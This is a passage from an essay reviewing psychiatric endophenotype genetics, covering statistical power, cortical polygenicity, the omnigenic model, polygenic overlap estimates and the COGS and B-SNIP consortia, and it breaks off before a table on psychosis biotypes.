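A larger study of brain volume had a similar result. Munafò and Flint cite this consortium study of 21,151 people, which found a variant that affects intracranial volume by 0.58% per allele. If the standard deviation of intracranial volume is about a tenth of the mean, the variant explains roughly 0.2% of the variance.

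The next table compares these results with two earlier ones. The last column gives the effect each study had an 80% chance of detecting at its own significance threshold, assuming unrelated participants.

| Trait | People | Largest effect reported | Effect the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (COMT, 2001) | 230 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Acceleration at the start of eye pursuit (2017) | 849 | about 5% | 4.8% |
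| Antisaccade errors (Minnesota, 2014) | 4,900 | under 1% | 0.8% |
| Intracranial volume (2012) | 21,151 | about 0.2% | 0.2% |

The largest reported effects in every row are close to the detection limit, so they shrink as the samples grow. The exaggeration in small COMT studies would produce the same pattern, but the four findings are not necessarily all false. Large studies can find real variants with effects of 0.2%, while a study of 230 people has almost no chance of doing so.

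### The case for brain structure

Brain structure is the best case for the original hope, because researchers can measure it reliably and consortia have scanned enough people for genome-wide studies. *The genetic architecture of the human cerebral cortex* (Grasby et al., 2020) combined brain scans from 51,665 people in 60 groups. It covered the surface area and thickness of the whole cortex and of each of 34 regions, giving 70 traits.

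Grasby and colleagues found 199 significant associations after correcting for the number of traits, 187 with cortical surface area and 12 with cortical thickness. Common variants together explained 34% of the variation in total surface area and 26% of the variation in average thickness. Polygenic scores from these results explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in a separate sample of 5,095 people. Most of the variants were therefore still unidentified, and Grasby and colleagues described the cortex as having a "highly polygenic architecture".

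That description does not show whether the cortex is genetically simpler than a psychiatric disorder, because a trait can have thousands of variants and still have fewer than schizophrenia. Matoba, Love and Stein (2020) compared the two directly in *Evaluating brain structure traits as endophenotypes using polygenicity and discoverability*, using published genome-wide results for 91 traits, including the cortical measures, five psychiatric disorders, cognition, smoking, drinking and height.

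The method estimates how many variants affect a trait, and how large their effects are, without needing to identify the variants. Most variants have no effect on a given trait, so their test statistics should follow the distribution expected from chance. Variants with an effect make the distribution wider. The method finds the mixture of the two kinds that best fits the results. For nearly half the traits, the best fit required two groups of variants with effects, one with larger effects than the other.

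Total surface area is not genetically simple in the sense that Gottesman and Gould had in mind. Matoba and colleagues estimated that 9,949 variants affect it (95% confidence interval 6,552 to 13,346), of which genome-wide studies had identified 20 at the time. If these variants account for 34% of the variance, each explains about 0.003% on average, and a study would need more than a million people for an 80% chance of detecting a variant with an effect of that size.

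Smaller parts of the brain did not necessarily have fewer variants affecting them, either. The estimates for individual regions ranged from 2,365 for the parahippocampal gyrus to 10,791 for the insula. The insula's estimate was slightly higher than the whole cortex's, though the confidence intervals overlap.

The cortex did, however, look simpler than the disorders. The two whole-cortex measures, total area and average thickness, had fewer variants than the psychiatric disorders as a group (FDR = 0.006), and those variants typically had larger effects (FDR = 4.3 × 10⁻⁹). The FDR, or false discovery rate, is a P-value adjusted for the number of comparisons, and Matoba and colleagues treated values below 0.05 as significant. They then compared each disorder separately with cortical surface area.

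| Disorder | Difference in number of variants (FDR) | Difference in typical effect size (FDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.01 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Schizophrenia | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Autism | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Depression and schizophrenia had significantly more variants than surface area, but only depression's variants had significantly smaller effects. When Matoba and colleagues removed depression from the group, the overall difference in effect size was no longer significant (FDR = 0.33).

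Depression may be a special case. Its diagnosis is less reliable than schizophrenia's, and because it is common, its patients are less extreme. Both problems would make the effects look smaller even if the biology of depression were no more complicated.

The result for schizophrenia is harder to interpret. Matoba and colleagues expressed each disorder's effects as they would appear in a study with equal numbers of patients and controls. This is the right scale for planning a study, but because it reflects the deliberate recruitment of patients, schizophrenia variants explain about 1.8 times as much variance on it as on the liability scale. Cortical surface area may therefore be closer to the genes than schizophrenia is, as the endophenotype argument holds, without offering geneticists a clear practical advantage.

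The comparison has several limitations, one of which probably favours the brain measures. Small studies tend to overestimate effects, and the studies of surface area had about 32,500 people on average, against about 194,000 for the behavioural traits. When Matoba and colleagues compared schizophrenia studies of increasing size, the estimated effects shrank as the studies grew, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers expect the estimates for the brain measures to shrink too as those studies grow.

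They also checked whether measurement error could explain the differences between brain regions. Regions that scanners measured more consistently seemed to be influenced by fewer variants with larger effects, but these correlations were no longer significant without three small regions that are hard to outline on a scan. The analysis also left out rare variants, which matter for schizophrenia, and any common variant with a very strong effect.

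Matoba and colleagues predicted that geneticists would need about 8 million people to find nearly all the common variants behind total cortical surface area, and more than 20 million for depression. They consider the smaller sample a real advantage, and it could grow as health databases add more brain scans. But nobody will scan 8 million brains soon, whereas genetic studies of depression can use questionnaires and medical records.

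Even a modest advantage could also help geneticists choose which variants to test in patients. Suppose they find 100 variants that affect surface area and test only those 100 in patients with schizophrenia. The significance threshold would then be 0.0005 instead of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and they would need fewer than half as many patients and controls to detect a given effect. This works only if the trait and the disorder share variants. In 2020 Matoba and colleagues knew of no significant genetic correlation between brain structure and schizophrenia, and thought measures of brain structure were unlikely to explain the disorder. Larger studies have since found weak correlations. Grasby and colleagues had already found significant genetic correlations between total surface area and both depression and ADHD.

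### Cognition and brain waves

The evidence is less favourable for cognition. Matoba and colleagues found that intelligence and reaction time involved more genetic variants, with smaller effects, than the whole-cortex measures did. Cognition is therefore among the most genetically complex endophenotypes, and it is also the one most likely to be a partial cause of schizophrenia.

A more recent study allows a rough comparison with schizophrenia. Wootton, Shadrin and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide association study in 404,302 individuals identifies 7 significant loci*, studied how much a person's reaction time varies from trial to trial. A sample of 404,302 people has an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.01% of the variance, but only seven regions of the genome reached significance.

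The 2022 schizophrenia study included about 320,000 people. After accounting for its unequal numbers of patients and controls and the advantage of recruiting patients, it provided as much information as a random sample of roughly 423,000 people measured on their liability to schizophrenia. The two studies therefore had about equal statistical power, but the schizophrenia study identified 342 variants.

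Part of this difference may come from measurement. Variability is hard to estimate from a few trials, and random error would hide many real effects. A longer test might reveal more variants, but it would be hard to give to 400,000 people. The comparison also covers only one cognitive measure, and others may do better. Still, the original expectation failed badly for this trait, because the diagnosis was much more useful for finding genes.

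Studies of brain waves have been much smaller. *Transcriptome-wide association study reveals two genes that influence mismatch negativity* combined data from several centres on the brain's response to an unexpected sound. A transcriptome-wide study uses the variants near each gene to predict how active the gene is, then tests whether that predicted activity is associated with the trait. Testing genes instead of individual variants reduces the number of tests from millions to thousands, so a smaller sample can produce a significant result.

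The study linked the response to two genes, *FAM89A* and *ENGASE*. The centres used slightly different versions of the sound test, and the study calls for replication in another large sample. Until then, the Minnesota results, which show no sign of large effects, remain the better guide to brain waves. Iacono wrote in 2018 that no psychiatric endophenotype had widely accepted genetic variants, except possibly resting heart rate, which psychiatric researchers had hardly considered as an endophenotype.

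### Where effects really are larger

Some genetic variants do have larger effects on a biological measure than on the related behaviour. Munafò and Flint report that a nicotine-receptor variant in the *CHRNA5-A3-B4* gene cluster explains 4% of the variation in levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, but only 1% of the variation in cigarettes smoked per day. A genome-wide study would therefore need about 1,000 smokers to detect the variant by measuring cotinine, compared with 4,000 if it counted cigarettes.

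This fourfold advantage does not show that cotinine has simpler genetics, because cotinine also measures nicotine intake more accurately than the number of cigarettes does. Smokers differ in how deeply they inhale, so two people who smoke the same number of cigarettes can take in very different amounts of nicotine. If the variant affects intake and cotinine measured intake perfectly, a correlation of only 0.5 between intake and the number of cigarettes would produce the fourfold difference, even if the same number of genes affected both measures.

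Cotinine is also a consequence of smoking, not a step between the gene and the habit. Its success therefore supports Flint and Munafò's point about reliability more than the theory that genes have larger effects on traits closer to them. It also suggests that a laboratory measure is most likely to help when the usual measure is poor. Self-reported smoking is a rough guide to nicotine intake, whereas the diagnosis of schizophrenia in a careful study can be more reliable than many laboratory tests.

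The theory works better for molecular traits. Matoba and colleagues give the example of chromatin accessibility, which is how easily proteins can reach a stretch of DNA. A single variant may explain most of the heritability of accessibility at one site, probably because few mechanisms can change it. Gene activity is a step further from the DNA. Variants still have large effects on it, but smaller than those on accessibility, because cells can raise or lower a gene's activity in several ways, such as by changing how quickly they break down its RNA.

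Matoba and colleagues suggest that the same pattern extends to the brain. Surface area may depend mainly on how many times certain cells divide before birth, while depression may involve many kinds of cell, at different ages and in different tissues. Grasby and colleagues found some support for the idea about surface area. The variants that affect it are concentrated in stretches of DNA that are active in the fetal brain, especially in the cells that divide to produce neurons.

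Gottesman and Gould's claim that fewer biological steps mean simpler genetics therefore has some truth, but most psychiatric endophenotypes are too many steps from the genes to benefit much. There is some evidence that fewer variants influence cortical surface area than schizophrenia or depression, but good evidence that those variants have larger effects only in the comparison with depression. For cognitive tests and brain waves, there is no good evidence of either fewer variants or larger effects. Molecular traits can have both, but a trait that depends mainly on one gene can reveal only a small part of the risk of a disorder with thousands of variants.

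Munafò and Flint proposed reversing the order, so that geneticists would first find variants by studying diagnoses or questionnaires in very large samples, and then use endophenotypes measured in the laboratory to learn what those variants do. *Assessing the utility of intermediate phenotypes for genetic mapping of psychiatric disease* (2014) also concluded that these traits would be most valuable for understanding mechanisms. COMT researchers had also started with a variant and studied its effects on laboratory measures, but their variant had no secure link to the disorder.

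This approach needs much smaller samples. A test of one variant chosen in advance can use a threshold of P < 0.05, so detecting a variant that explains 0.1% of a trait's variance requires about 7,900 people instead of 40,000. Choosing participants by genotype, as Munafò and Flint suggested, reduces the number further. If the allele occurs on 20% of chromosomes, a study that recruits equal numbers of people with two copies and with none needs only about 2,500. But only 4% of people carry two copies, so researchers would have to start from a database of more than 30,000 people with known genotypes. A separate laboratory test on 2,500 people is still a large undertaking, and many variants behind psychiatric disorders probably have smaller effects than the one assumed here.

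## Why thousands of variants affect both the traits and the disorders

Cortical surface area, performance on cognitive tests and the disorders themselves all turned out to be influenced by thousands of variants. Geneticists have since tried to explain why so much of the genome affects a single trait, and their work suggests that few of the measures psychiatrists chose as endophenotypes could have been genetically simple.

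### The size of the problem

The 2022 schizophrenia study has the largest sample so far, according to *Deciphering the shared genetic architecture between schizophrenia and suicide attempt*. It linked the disorder to 287 regions of the genome, and *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* reports that the researchers picked out 120 genes as likely causes.

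Even so, van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset* that these findings account for only about 5% of the heritability that comes from common variants. They estimate that explaining 90% of it would take 10,400 variants. These estimates rest on a statistical model, but the same model has worked well for height. Using data from an earlier study, it predicted that about 9,400 variants affect height. A study five times as large, with 5.4 million people, then found 9,683 variants that accounted for all of height's common-variant heritability.

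In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues (2025) combined genome-wide results from 1,056,201 cases. They found that the disorders fell into five overlapping groups. One included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and another included depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Genetic risk shared within a group explained, on average, about 66% of each disorder's genetic variance, and 238 regions of the genome were associated with at least one group. The genetic risk common to all 14 disorders pointed to very general processes, such as the control of gene activity.

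Nobody had good reason to expect so many variants when the search began. As late as 1989, Barton and Turelli wrote in a review that geneticists did not know whether most variation in a trait came from 5 to 20 places in the genome or from 100 or more.

### Could simple traits add up to a complex disorder?

According to the endophenotype theory, many variants may affect a disorder because several separate processes contribute to it, each influenced by a few variants. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin.

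The number of variants counts against this explanation for schizophrenia. If 20 separate traits produced the disorder and divided its 10,400 variants equally, each trait would still have 520. For each to have only ten, the disorder would need more than 1,000 traits. If the traits shared variants, each would have even more. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, accept that diseases combine several processes, but doubt that this can account for tens of thousands of variants unless the processes themselves are highly polygenic. We would then still need to explain why so many variants affect a single process.

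### The omnigenic model

In *An expanded view of complex traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) started from the genome-wide finding that the variants behind a disease lie across most of the genome, including near many genes with no apparent connection to the disease. This is surprising because one would expect the variants to cluster around genes with an obvious role in it.

One explanation is that genes influence each other's activity. A variant often changes the activity of a nearby gene, which geneticists call a cis effect. That gene's protein may alter the activity of other genes, which may alter others in turn, so the variant also has weaker effects on distant genes, called trans effects. For an average gene, most of the heritability of its activity comes from many small trans effects.

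Boyle and colleagues divided genes into two kinds: core genes, which affect a trait directly, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by changing the activity of core genes. They called the model "omnigenic" because the genes in a cell are so interconnected that almost any gene active in the relevant cells could affect the trait as a peripheral gene. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later put the idea into mathematical form in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

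Each peripheral variant has a very small effect, but there are a great many of them. According to *Chargaff’s second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, Boyle and colleagues thought that the genes active in a cell outnumber the core genes by at least 100 to one.

### A worked example

Suppose a trait is the combined activity of 100 core genes, and 10,000 peripheral genes are active in the same cells. Each gene has one variant, and all the variants are equally common. A core gene's variant changes that gene's activity by 1 unit. A peripheral gene's variant changes the activity of ten core genes by 0.05 units each. A variant's contribution to the trait's variance is proportional to the square of its effect on the trait.

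The peripheral genes have 100,000 small effects between them, so 1,000 of these reach each core gene. For one core gene, the contributions are

own variant: 1² = 1

peripheral variants: 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5

Together, the peripheral variants therefore account for 71% of the genetic variance in that gene's activity, although each has only a twentieth of the effect of the gene's own variant.

The peripheral variants' share of the whole trait depends on how much their effects cancel out. If each variant raises the activity of some core genes and lowers that of others at random, its effects partly cancel, and peripheral variants again account for 71%. If all ten of a variant's effects push the trait in the same direction, they add up to 0.5 units. The 10,000 peripheral variants then contribute 10,000 × 0.5², or 2,500, compared with 100 from the core genes' own variants, so peripheral variants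 account for 96% of the total.

Geneticists would still find the core genes first. If common variants explain 30% of the variance in the trait and the peripheral effects are random, each core variant explains about 0.09% of the variance. A study would need about 46,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a core variant, and about 1.8 million for the same chance of detecting a peripheral one.

Suppose this trait is one cause of a psychiatric disorder. By measuring the trait instead of the disorder, researchers avoid everything that happens between the two, including the disorder's other causes. But all 10,100 variants still affect the trait, because the regulatory network comes before it. A trait can therefore be closer to the genes than a disorder is and still involve thousands of genes.

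### Objections to the model

Other geneticists accepted that gene regulation spreads small effects widely, but questioned whether dividing genes into core and peripheral is useful. Nobody can list the core genes for schizophrenia in advance, because nobody knows the biology well enough to say which genes act on it directly. Whether a gene acts directly also depends on the trait chosen, so COMT, for example, acts directly on dopamine but only indirectly on working memory. A gene that controls dozens of core genes counts as peripheral under the definition, however important it is. The model's proponents call such genes "master regulators", which makes the division less clear.

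Critics also pointed out that much of the evidence for the omnigenic model fits older theory. Since Fisher's work in 1918, geneticists have known that many small effects can add up to a continuous trait. If thousands of variants affect a disorder, the strongest ones will explain little of its heritability and the rest will be spread across the genome, whether or not they act through a small set of core genes. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports the related criticisms that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that researchers should not look only for core genes.

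Boyle et al. (2017), in *Omnigenic Model*, replied to such commentary that geneticists could no longer expect every risk variant to have a simple mechanistic effect on disease, and needed a new way to think about how variants act. The reply is fair because Fisher's theory describes how small effects combine but doesn't explain why so many genes have them. But it doesn't show that the omnigenic explanation is right. To show that, researchers would have to trace the effects of peripheral variants through core genes, which requires very large studies of gene activity in the relevant cells.

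This dispute matters little for endophenotypes, because both sides accept that thousands of variants affect a typical complex trait, and neither gives a reason to think a brain-wave measure is an exception.

### Three molecules in the blood

Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues used UK Biobank data to look for core genes in three traits with well-understood biology: the blood levels of urate, a waste product that the kidneys remove; IGF-1, a protein that helps the body respond to growth hormone; and testosterone. If closeness to biology makes a trait genetically simple, these traits should be much simpler than anything psychiatrists measure.

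| Molecule | People | Separate genome-wide signals | Known genes close to a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urate | 318,526 | 222 | 8 of 10 involved in moving urate through the kidneys |
| IGF-1 | 317,114 | 354 | 10 of 14 that control its release |
| Testosterone, women | 142,778 | 79 | 31 of 61 that make or process steroid hormones (women and men combined) |
| Testosterone, men | 146,339 | 127 | |

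The strongest signals were easy to interpret, unlike those for most diseases. Six of the ten strongest for urate lay near genes for proteins that carry urate between blood and urine. That count slightly overstates the match with independently known biology, since researchers had discovered some of these genes through earlier genome-wide studies of urate. But the signals for IGF-1 and testosterone also fit the known biochemistry, so these traits do seem to have core genes.

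The core pathways account for little of the heritability. The region around the urate transporter gene *SLC2A9* contributed 20% of urate's common-variant heritability, but otherwise the core pathways contributed between about 1% and 11%. Most of the rest was spread almost evenly across the genome.

To estimate how many variants affect each trait, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues first calculated what share of common variants are linked to at least one variant with an effect. The share was 45% to 50% for urate, IGF-1 and male testosterone, and 30% for female testosterone. They then simulated traits with different numbers of causal variants to see which came closest to the real data. From this, they estimated around 10,000 causal variants for each trait, which they consider conservative.

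This is strong evidence that a trait can be close to known biochemistry and still be highly polygenic. It supports two of the omnigenic model's claims, that core genes exist and that they explain only a small share of heritability. The study could not test whether the other variants act through the core genes, because no dataset on trans effects in the relevant cells was large enough. Critics could therefore still explain the results with ordinary polygenic theory.

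The testosterone results also show that a single measurement can reflect more than one trait. The genetic correlation between men's and women's testosterone levels was about zero. In men, a feedback loop between the brain and the testes controls much of the level, while in women the adrenal glands, which lie outside that loop, make about half of the hormone. A psychiatric measure like the P300 could also depend on different processes in different people, and researchers know far less about what controls it.

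### Sharing variants without a genetic correlation

Because thousands of variants affect each trait, many variants are bound to affect more than one. Researchers use a method called MiXeR to estimate how many variants affect both of two traits, only the first, only the second, or neither. MiXeR counts a variant as shared even if it affects the two traits in opposite directions.

In a 2026 preprint, *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues applied MiXeR to brain scans and six disorders. They estimated that 94.4% of the variants that affect total cortical surface area also affect schizophrenia. But only about half of these shared variants affected the two in the same direction, so their effects largely cancel out in the genetic correlation. The overlap is therefore weaker support for surface area as an endophenotype than it first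 appears.

The imbalance in numbers weakens the correlation further. If the variants' effects on each trait are of similar size, then

genetic correlation = ρ × (shared variants) / √(variants for trait 1 × variants for trait 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of effects among the shared variants. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 1,651 variants affect surface area, which makes it simpler than any of the six disorders, although Matoba and colleagues' method had given a far higher number. About 1,560 of them are shared with schizophrenia. With 10,400 variants for schizophrenia, the fraction is

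1,560 / √(1,651 × 10,400) ≈ 0.38

Even if all the shared variants affected surface area and schizophrenia in perfect proportion, the genetic correlation could not exceed 0.38, and surface area could account for only about 14% of schizophrenia's common-variant heritability. Because about half of the shared variants affect the two in the same direction and half in opposite directions, the correlation between their effects (ρ) is close to zero, and so is the genetic correlation.

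This fits the evidence from polygenic scores fairly well. *Schizophrenia Polygenic Risk During Typical Development Reflects Multiscale Cortical Organization* found no association between schizophrenia scores and surface area. Chou and colleagues found slightly smaller surface areas in volunteers with high scores, but a small departure from an even split would be enough to produce that difference.

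Surface area has a more consistent genetic relationship with some other disorders. Only 24% of the variants it shares with ADHD, and 38% of those it shares with depression, affect both in the same direction, so the shared variants that raise the risk of these disorders tend to be associated with a smaller cortical surface. The disorders resemble each other genetically much more than they resemble the brain measures. On average, 79% of the variants that two disorders share affect both in the same direction.

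### Why shared variants do not show a shared mechanism

Overlap this large is common among highly polygenic traits. Frei, Holland and colleagues (2019), in *Bivariate causal mixture model quantifies polygenic overlap between complex traits*, estimated that 8,300 variants affect schizophrenia and that all of them also affect years of education, yet the genetic correlation between the two is close to zero. *The shared genetic basis of mood instability and psychiatric disorders* found that 97% of schizophrenia variants also affect mood instability, with a genetic correlation of only 0.11.

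Even white blood cell counts share on average about 46% of their variants with cortical surface area, according to *Genetic Overlap Between Global Cortical Brain Structure, C-Reactive Protein*. The immune system may well affect brain development, but this overlap is weak evidence that it does. A variant that changes a widely active gene could alter both the production of white cells in the bone marrow and the division of cells in the fetal brain, through separate effects.

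The directions of the effects are more informative about mechanism than the number of shared variants. If a smaller cortex were a major cause of schizophrenia, variants that shrink the cortex should consistently raise the risk. An even split between raising and lowering the risk would be expected if most of the variants affect the cortex and schizophrenia by separate routes. A small causal effect could still exist, because a variant's other effects on schizophrenia could easily outweigh its effect through the cortex.

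Measuring the whole cortex may also hide effects in particular regions. Zhang and colleagues found 12 places in the genome associated with all six disorders and with the surface area of at least one region. Most enlarged some regions and shrank others, and only three had consistent effects. One of the three was associated with just two regions, the primary visual cortex and part of the posterior cingulate cortex. Zhang and colleagues concluded that broad measures of the cortex are unlikely to serve as endophenotypes. Narrower measures may do better, but one such variant is weak evidence for this.

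The 94.4% figure also needs some caution. MiXeR assumes that variants with an effect are spread evenly across the genome and that their effects follow a normal distribution. Van der Meer and colleagues note that when the estimated overlap is very high, as it often is for psychiatric disorders, the data may not distinguish the estimate from the maximum possible overlap.

### How close to the gene a measure must be

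A measure has simple genetics when it depends mainly on one gene. In the worked example, a core gene's own variant accounts for 0.3% of the genetic variance in the trait, but 29% of the genetic variance in that gene's activity. If common variants explain 30% of the variation in the gene's activity, a study that measures this activity needs about 420 people to detect the variant, compared with 46,000 for a study that measures the trait.

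A chemical's level can be nearly as simple genetically if one enzyme or transporter largely controls it. Van der Meer and colleagues report that only a few dozen variants explain most of the common-variant heritability of some blood markers. Urate is an intermediate case. If a single variant accounted for the whole contribution of *SLC2A9*, it would explain about 6% of the variation in urate, and a study of about 600 people could detect it. But most of urate's heritability would still come from thousands of other variants.

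With COMT, the advantage of measuring close to the gene disappears quickly. A very small sample would be enough to detect Val158Met's effect if researchers measured enzyme activity directly. But prefrontal dopamine also depends on how much of it cells make and release, and card-sorting performance depends on much besides dopamine, so researchers could not reliably detect the variant's effect on card sorting.

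A disorder can itself have a few strong genetic signals when it depends on a particular chemical. Grotzinger and colleagues found such signals for alcohol-use disorder in the genes for alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, and for nicotine dependence in a cluster of nicotine-receptor genes. These genes are relatively easy to find because they affect how the body handles or responds to one substance. For the same reason, they explain little about why people become dependent on other substances.

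A measure this close to one gene also captures very little of a complex disorder. If the peripheral effects in the example are random, each of the 100 core genes accounts for only 1% of the trait's genetic variance. Measuring one gene's activity makes that gene's variant 100 times as prominent, but leaves out the other 99% of the variance. Researchers could measure all 100 genes separately only if they already knew which genes to measure, and endophenotypes were supposed to help identify those genes.

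## COGS, B-SNIP and the biotypes of psychosis

Two large American consortia based their research on endophenotypes. The Consortium on the Genetics of Schizophrenia (COGS) used them to look for genes, as Gottesman and Gould had proposed. The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), which also ran the eye-tracking studies described earlier, came to use them to sort patients with psychosis into new groups called biotypes. Sorting patients this way does not require the measures to have simple genetics.

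### The COGS family study

COGS first studied families that each included one patient with schizophrenia, at least one healthy sibling and both parents. Greenwood, Swerdlow and colleagues (2013), in *Genome-wide linkage analyses of 12 endophenotypes for schizophrenia*, genotyped 1,286 people from 296 families and measured endophenotypes in 1,004 of them. The 12 measures were prepulse inhibition, P50 suppression, the antisaccade task and nine tests of attention, memory and other mental abilities.

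All 12 were heritable, but only moderately, with estimates ranging from 16% for recognizing emotions in faces to 36% for the antisaccade task. The estimates were also unstable, since the figure for emotion recognition had been 32% in the first 183 families.

One region, 3p14 on chromosome 3, passed the study's threshold for genome-wide significance, a LOD score of 3.6. Its score was 4.0 for the antisaccade task, although a second method of analysis gave only 2.4. A region on chromosome 1 came close, with 3.5 for emotion recognition. Ten other peaks reached a lower threshold of 2.2, which geneticists call "suggestive".

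These results are weaker than they look because the study scanned the genome 12 times, once for each trait. Even if no gene affected any of the traits, a LOD score of 4.0 would turn up in the 12 scans about one time in five. The geneticists Eric Lander and Leonid Kruglyak, who proposed the thresholds, set the suggestive threshold so that about one region per scan would reach it by chance. COGS found 12 such regions, about as many as 12 scans should produce by chance.

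P50 suppression did not show even suggestive linkage anywhere in the genome, although the Denver group had reported a LOD score of 5.3 from only nine families. The COGS families were small and the study could detect only large effects, so this does not refute the Denver result. COGS also could not compare its endophenotypes with the diagnosis, because very few of its families had more than one member with schizophrenia.

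The COGS researchers concluded that their endophenotypes seemed highly polygenic and might not be genetically simpler than schizophrenia. They gave prepulse inhibition as an example. Studies had found abnormalities in at least 20 brain regions in schizophrenia, five of which help control prepulse inhibition in mammals, so different patients could have the same deficit for different reasons.

### The COGS genome-wide study

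In its second phase, COGS recruited 1,411 unrelated patients and 1,500 healthy people, according to *21.2 FAMILIAL RISK FOR SCHIZOPHRENIA* (Braff, 2018). Braff describes endophenotypes as up to ten times as powerful for finding genes as comparing patients with controls. An advantage that large is plausible only in a random sample of the population, not in studies that deliberately recruit patients.

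Greenwood, Lazzeroni and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide Association of Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia*, tested all 12 traits except P50 in 623 patients and 910 healthy people of European or Latino ancestry. They calculated that this sample of 1,533 had an 80% chance of detecting a variant only if it explained at least 2.5% of a trait's variance. A variant that explained 0.2%, a more realistic figure, would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching significance.

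Seven regions nevertheless passed the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing that threshold by 11, to allow for the number of traits, gives about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹.

| Trait | Nearest gene | P-value | Multiple of the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and mental flexibility | *NRG3* | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 |
| Spatial processing | *AJUBA* | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 |
| Continuous Performance Test | *BASP1* | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 |
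| Antisaccade task | *OR13C9* | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.7 |
| Spatial processing | *CCNE1* | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 |
| Sensorimotor dexterity | *C9orf135* | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.8 |
| Face memory | *KIF15* | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 |

None of the seven passes the threshold corrected for the number of traits. Greenwood and colleagues chose not to make this correction because each trait is a research subject of its own and they could have published the 11 results separately. That is reasonable for a reader who cares about only one trait, but the paper's main result is the total across all 11, which depends on how many traits the researchers tested.

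A better defence of the results is that COGS found seven positive results, while 11 scans, each with about a 5% chance of producing a false positive, should produce about half of one on average. This argument requires accurate P-values, which are doubtful for uncommon variants. The researchers analysed patients and controls of each ancestry separately before combining the results, and the smallest group had 83 people. They kept variants found on as few as 1% of chromosomes, so only one or two people in that group might carry such a variant, and a single unusual score could distort the result.

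The seven variants would each have to explain about 2% of the variance in their traits. For the antisaccade task, this conflicts with the figure of under 1% from the Minnesota study, which was three times as large. The B-SNIP eye-movement study also found no significant antisaccade association in its whole sample. The COGS paper had no replication sample. Greenwood and colleagues suggested using the COGS families and participants of African ancestry for replication, but no replication of any of the seven regions appears to have been published.

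Greenwood and colleagues also argued that their results overlap with the genetics of schizophrenia. Of the 108 regions that geneticists had linked to the disorder by 2014, 39 were associated with at least one COGS endophenotype. For this comparison they used a much looser threshold, P < 10⁻⁴, which 1,070 regions passed. With about a million independent tests per trait, roughly 100 results per trait should pass by chance, or 1,100 across 11 traits.

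Some of the 39 overlaps must therefore be coincidences. The 1,070 regions average one per 2.8 million DNA letters. If a COGS result counts as a match when it falls within a half-million-letter stretch around a schizophrenia region, chance alone would produce about 18 matches, or about 33 if the stretch is a million letters, as it may be where genes are long. Some of the overlap may be real, but the paper does not report how many matches would be expected by chance. The best single case is *HCN1*, a schizophrenia gene that came close to genome-wide significance for spatial memory (P = 8.3 × 10⁻⁸) and also affects spatial memory in mice.

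### B-SNIP changes its question

B-SNIP started in 2007 with a different aim, which was to find biological features that schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and psychotic bipolar disorder share, and features that distinguish them. Parker, Trotti and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, recount that the consortium found no clinically useful match between biology and diagnosis. Patients with schizophrenia did worst on most tests and bipolar patients did best, but the groups overlapped heavily. According to *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum*, a sympathetic commentary, these two groups differed in cognition by less than half a standard deviation.

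Like Gottesman and Gould, the researchers suspected that the diagnoses were at fault rather than their own measures, and they began to look for groups that cut across the diagnoses. Their funder, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), encouraged this approach. NIMH's *Biomarkers outperform symptoms in parsing psychosis subgroups* (2015) connects the work to the Research Domain Criteria, its programme that lets scientists design studies without using the traditional diagnoses.

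### How the researchers made the biotypes

Brett Clementz, Carol Tamminga and their colleagues described the method in *Identification of Distinct Psychosis Biotypes Using Brain-Based Biomarkers* (2016). It had five steps:

1. They tested 711 patients: 312 with schizophrenia, 173 with schizoaffective disorder and 226 with psychotic bipolar disorder. The tests covered general cognition, eye movements towards and away from a target, and the ability to hold back a response at a stop signal. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical responses to paired sounds and to rare sounds among common ones.
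2. They kept 39 measures that differed between patients and 278 healthy people. Many of these overlapped, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measures with a few weighted sums. This left nine scores.
3. They put the nine scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. They estimated how many groups the data contained. One method slightly favoured four groups, but not significantly over three, and a second method favoured three.
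5. They divided the patients into three groups with an algorithm called k-means.

K-means starts with three provisional centres and assigns each patient to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its patients, reassigns everyone, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

W = Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ stands for the nine scores of patient i, and mᵢ for the centre of that patient's group. The B-SNIP groups stopped changing within 14 rounds.

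The researchers then summarized the differences between the groups with two scores. One, "cognitive control", combines general cognition with the ability to suppress responses. The other, "sensorimotor reactivity", mainly reflects how strongly the brain responds to sounds and how much background activity it shows. The table gives some of the original measures as differences from healthy people, in standard deviations.

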